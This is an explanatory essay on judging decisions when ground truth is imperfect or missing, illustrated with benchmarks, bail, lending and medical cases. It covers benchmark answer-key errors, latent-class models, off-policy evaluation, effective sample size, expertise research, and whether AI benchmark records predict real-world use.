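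One way to get a better standard is to test the grading criteria on patches already known to be good or bad. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task and write the grading criteria themselves. Each task's author then writes a deliberately bad patch to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro.

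In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's original patch in 80% of tasks. Reviewers often found subtle problems in the original human-written patches, and in one case an AI agent found a security vulnerability. The best model in Cognition's October comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Some criteria concern design and style, on which good maintainers can disagree, so a low score does not mean that most of a model's patches fail to work.

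### Physics answers that were right after all

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several of them wrong. The experts who had supplied those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

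This kind of rechecking starts from disagreements, so it can miss a mistake that the expert and the AI both make. Such mistakes are probably rare here because the answers are hard to guess. But some experts used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

Ground truth errors are common in older physics benchmarks too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors across six benchmarks and attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6P/18.

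Some of the corrected scores should be interpreted cautiously. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but Ansari and colleagues had dropped 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in separate runs. If it had also earned no credit on those questions in the original scoring, dropping them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, provides better evidence because auditors reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered, repairing 29 and dropping only one. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

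### Judging a decider that is better than its standard

If someone knows how accurate the standard is, they can work backwards from the measured agreement m. With independent errors, the decider's accuracy is

a = (m + r − 1)/(2r − 1).

If a system scores 86% against a standard that is right 90% of the time, its corrected accuracy is 95%. This result is sensitive to r, the standard's assumed accuracy. If the standard is right 88% of the time, the same score implies an accuracy of 97.4%, and if it is right 92% of the time, 92.9%. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes in head scans, accounts for this uncertainty by repeating a similar correction 50,000 times with different plausible values for the radiologists' accuracy.

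Some scores imply an impossible accuracy. For example, a score of 92% against a standard thought to be 90% accurate implies an accuracy of 102.5%. Either the standard is more accurate than people thought, or the decider makes some of the same mistakes as the standard. When nobody knows how accurate the standard is, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "agreement" instead of accuracy.

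Another approach is adjudication, in which a more careful judge reviews the cases where the decider and the standard disagree. For the 95% decider above, this means reviewing 140 cases out of 1,000. Even with a perfect adjudicator, the decider's measured accuracy would be 95.5%, because nobody reviews the five cases that both got wrong. The overestimate always equals e, the share of cases that both get wrong. If e is 3%, a decider that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong only 2% of the time. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for judging medical tests without a perfect standard, says that experts typically advise against adjudication because of this bias. Having the adjudicator also review a random sample of the agreements would provide an estimate of e.

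Adjudication works only if the adjudicator can recognize the better answer. A physicist can recheck a calculation step by step, but a third opinion on a job candidate may be as noisy as the first two. Other kinds of evidence can help the adjudicator. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* describes a trial that used antibody tests, repeat laboratory tests, and hospital and death records to settle cases where a rapid test and the standard test gave different results.

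Latent-class models need no trusted standard at all. They treat the truth as unobserved and estimate how accurate each judge is from the pattern of agreement between them. In a simple version with three judges, independent errors and two possible answers, let m₁₂ be how often judges 1 and 2 agree, and so on for the other pairs. The agreement formula then gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2m₁₂ − 1)(2m₁₃ − 1)/(2m₂₃ − 1).

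Suppose an AI system agrees with one expert in 86% of cases and with another in 81.5%, while the experts agree with each other in 78%. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81. If all three do better than chance, 2a₁ − 1 is 0.9, so the AI system's accuracy, a₁, is 95%. The same calculation gives 90% and 85% for the experts. The AI system is therefore more accurate than both experts, and we can work this out without knowing the right answer in any individual case.

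Shared errors can reverse this conclusion. If the two experts have the same accuracies as before but make more of the same mistakes, they might agree in 85% of cases. The formula would then estimate an accuracy of 90% for the AI system and 95% and 89% for the experts, so the AI system would seem worse than one of the experts. The three agreement rates alone can't be used to detect shared errors, because they are just enough to calculate the three accuracies. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that independence often fails in medicine, since different tests may measure the same substance or all work less well on mild cases. AI models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes.

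These models also require every judge to be assessing the same underlying condition, as *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out. That is plausible for three tests for one infection, but less so for a new employee's supervisor rating, sales figures and reviews from colleagues, because agreement among those may reflect popularity as much as good work.

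## Outcomes of the options not taken

Even a perfect record of outcomes covers only the options people chose. It leaves out how jailed defendants would have behaved after release and how rejected candidates would have done in the job. An AI system that takes over these decisions will sometimes choose differently from the people it replaces, and the old records may contain no outcomes for those choices.

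### Potential outcomes and selective labels

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each available option. Let Y(release) be 1 if a defendant would miss court or commit a crime after release, and 0 otherwise. Every defendant has a value of Y(release), including those the judge jails, but the records contain it only for those who went free. For a jailed defendant, Y(release) is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under an option the judge did not take.

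*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data in which human decisions determine which cases have known outcomes, or "labels". Judges try to release the people they consider safe, so released defendants aren't a random sample. A risk tool could predict well for them but badly for people in jail, and testing it on released defendants wouldn't reveal the problem. Money also affects whose outcomes are known. A judge may set bail rather than order detention, and a defendant who cannot pay may then stay in jail (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

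Some disagreements between a person and an AI system are still easy to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. Repayment records showed which decision was right when an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that an officer had refused and the system would have approved. Past data are therefore much more useful for testing a stricter lending rule than a more lenient one.

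### Judges who differ in leniency

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges more or less at random, so that each sees similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail, for example by missing court. The strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 fail. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the 10 riskiest. If 7 of those 10 were among the failures, 11 failures remain among the other 80 people. The algorithm has then done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only known outcomes.

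Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They found that the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. In a broader simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.)

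These large figures depend on a stronger assumption than contraction does. In the simulation, the algorithm releases some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. Contraction avoids this but can only test rules that jail more people than the lenient judge. It also keeps that judge's own 10 detentions, so it tests the judge and the algorithm together. Neither method shows what would happen in a courtroom, where judges could ignore the algorithm.

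Later work supports the more modest claim that some judges misjudge risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would have performed from data produced by another. ("Policy" is the technical term for a decision rule.) The basic method is inverse-propensity scoring, which *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson:

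V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] · r.

The sum Σ runs over all past cases, and the symbols mean:

- V: the estimated average outcome under the new rule
- n: the number of past cases
- x: what the records show about a case, such as the charge and the defendant's age
- a: the option that the decider chose in that case
- r: the outcome that followed, here 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise
- μ(a|x): the probability that the old rule would choose option a in a case like x
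- π(a|x): the probability that the new rule would choose it

The ratio π/μ is the weight of a case. If the old rule released one in 50 defendants of some type and the new rule would release all of them, each released defendant has a weight of 50 because they represent 50 defendants. If the new rule would never have made the old rule's choice, the case has a weight of zero.

Suppose a court had 10,000 defendants of this type and released 2% of them as if at random. Only those 200 outcomes are informative about a rule that would release everyone, so the 10,000 cases are no more informative than 200 ordinary observations. If 60 of the 200 fail, the estimate is 50 × 60/10,000 = 30%. Its standard error, the typical error due to chance, is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the court had released all 10,000 and 30% had failed, the standard error would be 0.46 points.

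The simple formula is slightly less precise if each defendant independently had a 2% chance of release, because the number released then also varies. If the court released 220 people and 66 failed, the formula would give 33%, although 30% of those released failed. The extra variation raises the standard error to about 3.9 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n removes most of that increase.

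The method requires overlap: the old rule must sometimes have chosen each option that the new rule would choose. If the court had released nobody, μ(release|x) would be zero and there would be no outcomes to reweight, so the data would be compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%.

#### The doubly robust estimator

Another approach is to build a model that predicts the outcome of each option, and average its predictions for the options the new rule would choose. This is the direct method. It has less random error than weighting, but if the model is wrong, so is the estimate. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two. For a new rule that always chooses a definite option π(x), their estimator is

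V = (1/n) Σ { q(x, π(x)) + [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] · (r − q(x, a)) },

where q(x, a) is the model's prediction for option a. The estimator starts from the prediction, then uses the weighted errors on known cases to correct it.

In the example, suppose the court released 200 defendants and 60 of them failed, but the outcome model predicts a 20% failure rate for everyone. The model therefore predicts 40 failures among the 200, which is 20 too few. Each released defendant has a weight of 50, so the correction is 50 × 20/10,000 = 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 20% to the correct 30%. Suppose instead that the outcome model correctly predicts 30%, but the analyst wrongly believes that the court released 4% of such defendants and so gives each released defendant a weight of 25. The model's errors add up to zero, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weight, and the estimate stays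 at 30%.

| Assumed chance of release | Weighting alone | Doubly robust, model predicts 30% | Doubly robust, model predicts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4% (wrong) | 15% | 30% | 25% |

The bias is the product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right. In the bottom right cell, the outcome model is 10 points too low and the weights are half what they should be, so the estimate is 10 × 0.5 = 5 points too low.

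*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested these methods on rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as sending an offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. When Li replaced the true probabilities of the old rule's choices with estimates, the share of test settings in which simple weighting failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. The doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Li also warns that evaluating a rule on the data used to build it gives an overly optimistic result. Building the rule on one part of the data and testing it on another removed this bias, although this evaluates the procedure for building rules rather than the final rule. Splitting the data only to fit the outcome model didn't remove the bias.

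### When the decider knew more than the records show

The estimate in the example depends on the assumption that the court chose the 200 defendants as if at random. Suppose instead that it released them because a relative of each came to the hearing and promised to bring them back, and the file doesn't mention this. Their failure rate is 30%, but the rate for the other 9,800 might be 50%. The weighted estimate would still be 30%, although the true rate for releasing everyone would be about 49.6%. The doubly robust estimator would have the same error, since both of its models rely on the same file. This problem is called hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes it as likely in pretrial release, because judges probably rely on information that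 the data don't fully capture.

Without assumptions about unrecorded factors, the data give only bounds. Suppose a court releases 60% of defendants and 20% of those fail, which is 12% of all defendants. Releasing everyone would produce a failure rate between 12%, if none of the jailed defendants failed, and 52%, if all of them did. Assuming that the jailed are at least as risky as the released raises the lower bound to 20%. Assuming also that their odds of failing are at most twice as high lowers the upper bound to about 25%.

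The factor of two is a guess. *Sensitivity analysis* means varying such guesses to see when the conclusion changes, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) develops a version for bail decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests the bolder assumption that if experts consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant, those defendants would have failed. This fills in the missing outcomes, but it assumes that the experts are right, so it can't be used to test whether they jail too many people.

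*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a false improvement can look. Rhee trained AI systems to choose drugs for stroke treatment, using the records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. In one version, the AI's choices appeared better than the physicians', with an estimated gain of 0.0101 and a p-value of 0.0002. A standard test suggested that an unrecorded factor would have to be very strong to account for the gain.

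The problem came from scoring outcomes by patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. Sicker patients tended to get more intensive treatment and to end up more disabled, and in the evaluation this pattern could look like an effect of the drugs. When Rhee scored patients relative to the outcome their condition on arrival predicted, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The standard test had missed the problem because it checks for factors missing from the records, and stroke severity was recorded.

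### Randomizing in order to learn

Deliberate randomization removes hidden confounding, because a lottery doesn't depend on anything the judge knows. It also records the exact value of μ. If a court released 2% of a group by lottery, the calculation with 200 outcomes would be fully justified.

Releasing defendants at random raises serious ethical problems. About 60 of the 200 released defendants would fail, and if some of those failures were crimes, there would be victims who never agreed to the experiment. Halving the standard error would take four times as many releases, and so about 240 failures. Two defendants with identical files would also get different treatment, and one would go to jail because of a lottery. But a court that jails all 10,000 defendants and never randomizes has no way to find out how many would have failed if released. If the true failure rate is 30%, it is jailing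 7,000 people who would have caused no trouble.

One compromise is to randomize only where the right decision is unclear. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the same trade-off for online recommendations, where a bad choice does much less harm. If a company knows nothing about either the rules it will want to test or how people will respond, choosing uniformly at random protects best against the worst case. With some knowledge, it can do far better. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations from a system that favoured promising items were as useful for testing a good recommender as 100,000 from uniform choice, because most of the uniform data covered items that no sensible rule would recommend. A court could similarly randomize only among borderline defendants, although it would learn little about those it considers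 most dangerous.

#### Randomizing the advice

Researchers can also randomize the advice a judge receives and leave the decision to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either requires cash bail or releases the defendant without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and eight or nine facts about criminal history.

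Count a decision as an error if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who wouldn't have offended. The second kind of error is invisible, but simple algebra gives

error rate = 2 × (share released who offend) + (share given cash bail) − (share who would offend if released),

where each share is out of all defendants. Nobody knows the last term. But randomization makes it the same on average with and without advice, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose that without advice, 25% of defendants get cash bail and 20% go free and offend, and that with advice these figures are 30% and 17%. Advice then changes the error rate by 2 × (−3) + 5 = −1 percentage point. The trial can measure whether advice helps even though it can't measure how often the judge is wrong.

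In Dane County, the recommendations made the judge agree with the formula about 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't significantly improve the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the formula would have done by itself. This can only be bounded, because no defendant went through a system without a judge. With data from one group of human decisions, and both kinds of error counted equally, D’Amour's version of the bound has a width of

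2 × (share of defendants the judge refused to release and the AI would release).

The factor of two arises because each such defendant counts either as an error by the AI that the judge avoided or as an error by the judge that the AI avoided. If the share is 10%, the difference in error rates is uncertain by 20 points. Combining both groups in the trial narrows the range. The formula tended to be harsher than the judge, which helps keep the uncertain share small. Both the formula and a large language model did worse than the judge overall.

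The Dane County and New York results conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on a large set of local cases and compared it with judges at the same release rate. The Dane County comparison tested a much simpler formula with its own, stricter threshold for cash bail. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still make many errors if it recommends bail too often.

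### Decisions with no overlap

The old rule may have always made the same choice in a certain kind of case, perhaps because the law required it. For example, a hiring policy that rejects every applicant without a degree produces no data on how those applicants would have performed. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that existing estimators fail badly in its setting when the old rule involves no randomness. For search and recommendation lists, it uses the randomness in what people click on instead. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from elsewhere, such as other hospitals or countries. Similarly, a court that always jails certain defendants could look at a neighbouring county that releases such defendants, but it would have to assume that the two counties' defendants behave alike.

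One-off decisions such as a merger or a war offer little evidence about the options not taken. A company can merge with a particular rival only once, under conditions that won't recur. Other companies' mergers provide some evidence, but each board had its own reasons, many of them unrecorded, and analysts disagree about which deals are similar enough to compare. A government that goes to war never sees what would have happened if it had kept negotiating.

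Randomization wouldn't solve this either. Suppose a board flipped a fair coin to decide whether to merge with another company. The formula would estimate the merger's value as twice the observed profit if the coin came up "merge", and as zero otherwise. These estimates would be right on average over many identical boards, but there is only one board. Anyone checking a one-off decision has to rely on the output, the reasoning, and smaller predictions made along the way.

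### Overlap and effective sample size in a rating

Overlap and effective sample size seem worth including in a verifiability rating, because someone can calculate both before trusting an estimate. For overlap, the rating could record the share of cases in which the old rule had at least, say, a 1% chance of choosing what the new rule would choose. It should also record whether those chances come from a lottery or are estimates.

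Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give the usual formula, in which w is the weight of each case:

ESS = (Σw)²/Σw².

In the release example, 200 cases have a weight of 50 and the rest have zero, so ESS = 10,000²/(200 × 2,500) = 200. Uneven weights among the cases that count make the ESS much lower. If 100 cases have a weight of 10 and one has a weight of 1,000, the ESS of the 101 cases is only about four.

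| New rule | Past data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Give a drug to everyone | Trial in which 200 of 400 patients took it | 200 |
| Release a whole group of defendants | 10,000 cases, 2% released at random | 200 |
| AI choice of stroke drugs (Rhee) | 44,894 patients | 94 |
| AI choice of sepsis treatment (Lee et al.) | 500 patients | 1.9 |
| Hire people the firm has always rejected | Any number of rejections | 0 |

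The sepsis figure comes from Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. It is so low because treating sepsis takes a series of decisions, and each patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If physicians choose what the AI would choose half the time at each of ten steps, only one patient in 1,024 gets the AI's treatment throughout. In this study, a single patient carried two thirds of the total weight. With a 30% death rate, an effective sample of 1.9 would give a standard error of about 33 percentage points. Lee et al. point out that their main estimate uses an outcome model rather than these weights, so the figure doesn't directly measure that estimate's reliability. But it does mean there is little data to correct the outcome model if it is wrong.

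A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. Landesberg and Narayan used one language model's responses to estimate how well other models would do. Smoothing out the extreme weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Smoothing evens out the weights but adds no data about the responses the new model would typically give. For models that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the old responses were of that kind. Landesberg and Narayan suggest requiring at least 70%, a threshold they set for their own benchmark. Generating new responses and grading those ranked 94% of pairs correctly, but that method isn't available for court decisions, because past hearings can't be rerun.

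Li finds that effective sample size is useful for comparing datasets, but weak at showing which of several new rules a single dataset can evaluate reliably. It also depends on knowing the old rule's probabilities. With the true probabilities, it separated reliable from unreliable estimates fairly well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a poor model of the old rule, the score fell as low as 0.05, meaning that estimates with larger effective sample sizes were almost always less reliable. A rating should therefore give little credit for a large effective sample size if nobody recorded how the old decisions were made.

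Both entries describe a pair of rules, so the same decision can get different ratings for different AI systems. A court can use existing records to check a system that would release only people whom judges usually release. To check a system that would release everyone, the court would need evidence that those records don't contain, even if that system is the better of the two. Software developers mostly avoid this problem because they can run a program with and without a patch on the same inputs and compare the results.

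## When a track record shows skill

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for spotting typhoid fever early. He felt patients' tongues, predicted which of them would develop the disease, and was always right. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth took this story from the medical author Lewis Thomas to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. (Planning theorists use "wicked" differently, for problems whose definition people dispute.) In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it to their judgments. The physician's record looked excellent because every prediction came true, but it was no evidence that he could diagnose typhoid.

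### Six ways that past cases can match new ones

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where someone learns, L, with the target setting where they use what they learned, T. Its main example is a manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their later performance (L) and now uses the test to choose among new applicants (T).

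| Case | How L and T match | Hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| C | L lacks part of T | The firm hired nobody who scored below 10, so the manager never saw how low scorers perform | Wicked |
| D | T is only a part of L | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
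| E | They partly overlap, for systematic reasons | The people hired had excellent mentors, who raised their performance | Wicked |
| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

The typhoid physician is an example of case E because his own actions produced the outcomes he learned from. Pretrial release is an example of case C because the records lack outcomes for jailed defendants.

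Even a lot of random error doesn't make an environment wicked. Suppose a hiring test picks the better of two candidates only 55% of the time. With enough hires, the firm will learn that the test is weak. But if mentoring makes the same test look 90% accurate, more hires will only make the firm more confident in the wrong figure. Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions can be worse in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in some wicked ones. A kind environment lets people find out how good their judgments are, but doesn't guarantee that the judgments are good.

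### When experience produces skill

Often nobody has scored a person's past decisions, and the only evidence of skill is long experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when such a person's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein had studied successful ones, such as those of fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions:

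- The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is fast and clear.

People can develop skill at predicting an outcome when there are signs that help predict it and they have had enough practice to learn those signs. Fire commanders can meet both conditions, because a burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Share prices fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a rise, the price would already reflect it. Poker meets both conditions despite the luck involved, since good bets win more often over many hands.

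Confidence is poor evidence of skill. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Training school results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein summarize the professions in Shanteau's review:

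| Evidence of expertise | Poor performance despite experience | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

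Court judges and personnel selectors, who make two of the four recurring decisions, are in the middle column. The lists are only a rough guide, though. Insurance analysts are listed as experts, but the underwriters in the 2015 noise audit typically differed by 55% on the same case.

Professions are also too broad a category for judging skill. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A good record on one task can therefore lead people to trust a professional, or an AI system, on a related task where they have no skill.

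The two conditions are about human intuition, but algorithms can sometimes use cues too weak for people to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in 65. So an AI system may have skill in a field where human experts have little, but its users would need scored results to know this.

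### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such results for political forecasting over almost 20 years and published them in 2005. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election, and that the experts rated how likely each one was.

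Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Someone who always gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance can be perfectly calibrated if the outcomes are equally common, but those forecasts don't help tell one case from another.

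The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-third chance, although they did beat undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made them more accurate. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories ("foxes") did better than those who applied one big idea to everything ("hedgehogs"). When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

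Kahneman and Klein's conclusion from Tetlock's work, that long-term political forecasting is impossible, seems too strong. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects the popular reading of Tetlock's 2005 study, that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts, and notes that the study had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

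The 2024 paper scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters |
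|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better at forecasting on nuclear weapons but not on borders. But only three countries in the study (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The main comparison treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate observations, though many of them depend on the same three events. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories, and found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They describe the study as a way to start a conversation, and list small samples among its shortcomings.

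### Measuring how far a record carries over

Three measurements would help show whether a track record is good evidence about new decisions: how similar the checked cases are to the unchecked ones, how many cases someone has checked, and whether the decision-maker's actions changed the outcomes.

Similarity can be measured by sorting cases into types. Let wₖ be the share of new cases that are of type k, aₖ the decider's accuracy on checked cases of that type, and u the share of new cases whose type nobody has checked. If accuracy within each type stays the same, accuracy on the new cases is between

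Σ wₖaₖ and Σ wₖaₖ + u.

For example, suppose an AI system has written 1,000 patches that engineers have carefully checked.

| Type of patch | Checked patches | Accuracy | Share of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fix | 900 | 98% | 40% |
| Change across several files | 100 | 70% | 40% |
| Security fix | 0 | Unknown | 20% |

The system's overall record is 95.2%. On the new work, the checked types contribute 0.4 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 67.2%, and the security fixes could add from 0 to 20 points. Its accuracy there will therefore be between 67.2% and 87.2%, even if it is as good as before at each type of patch.

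Checked cases also have to be counted separately by type. The 900 routine fixes add nothing to what the engineers know about security fixes, and the 70% figure comes from only 100 patches, so its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points.

Sorting work by type can miss differences that nobody recorded. If engineers gave the system only the changes that looked easy, its 70% accuracy on changes across several files may be too high for such changes in general. The most direct fix is to check a random sample of the new work. With 100 patches and an accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 points, but the result would apply to the work the company wants to delegate.

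Recording predictions without letting anyone act on them can show whether the decider influences the outcomes. Suppose the typhoid physician touched 20 patients he expected to fall ill, and all 20 did. If he then predicted illness in 20 more patients by sight alone and only 2 fell ill, his accuracy without the infections would be 10%, not 100%. An employer can run the same check by hiding new employees' test scores from the supervisors who train and rate them.

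### When an AI system's record comes from tests

For an AI system, the record is often a set of benchmark scores. Benchmark tasks are the ones that happened to be available, rather than a random sample of what users will ask for. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't remove this bias.

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but this record did not carry over to helping the public with medical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether models could help 1,298 people in the UK work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and concluded that people would be better off with online searches or their own judgment.

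The team also read 30 of the conversations (Nature Asia, 2026). Users often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. An exam question already contains the relevant symptoms, but a patient has to decide which ones to mention. The exam record therefore leaves out part of the target setting, as in case C. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

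The evidence from software is similar. In METR's study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed their tests, even after METR allowed for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The gap may also change over time. The share of patches that maintainers would accept grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counts only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference is 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance. The tasks were also small. The original human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR comparison, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence about large changes.

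Benchmarks may be more useful for choosing between systems than for predicting how often one will fail. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks to predict missing scores from known ones. The predictions preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings of models, allowing a five-point margin. This is good evidence that skill carries over from one test to another, but it doesn't show that skill carries over to practical use.

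Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that rankings by average score do not hold outside the tested setting, and cites competitions in which rankings changed between public and hidden tasks. Patel proposes judging evaluations by predictive validity, the correlation between systems' ranks on the original tasks and on new ones. For example, if five systems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the original tasks and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the new ones, the correlation is 0.8.

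The rank correlation would help someone choose a system, but it isn't enough to decide whether to delegate at all. If every system's accuracy fell from around 90% to around 60% in use and the order stayed the same, the rank correlation would still be 1, so a delegator would also need to know about the drop.

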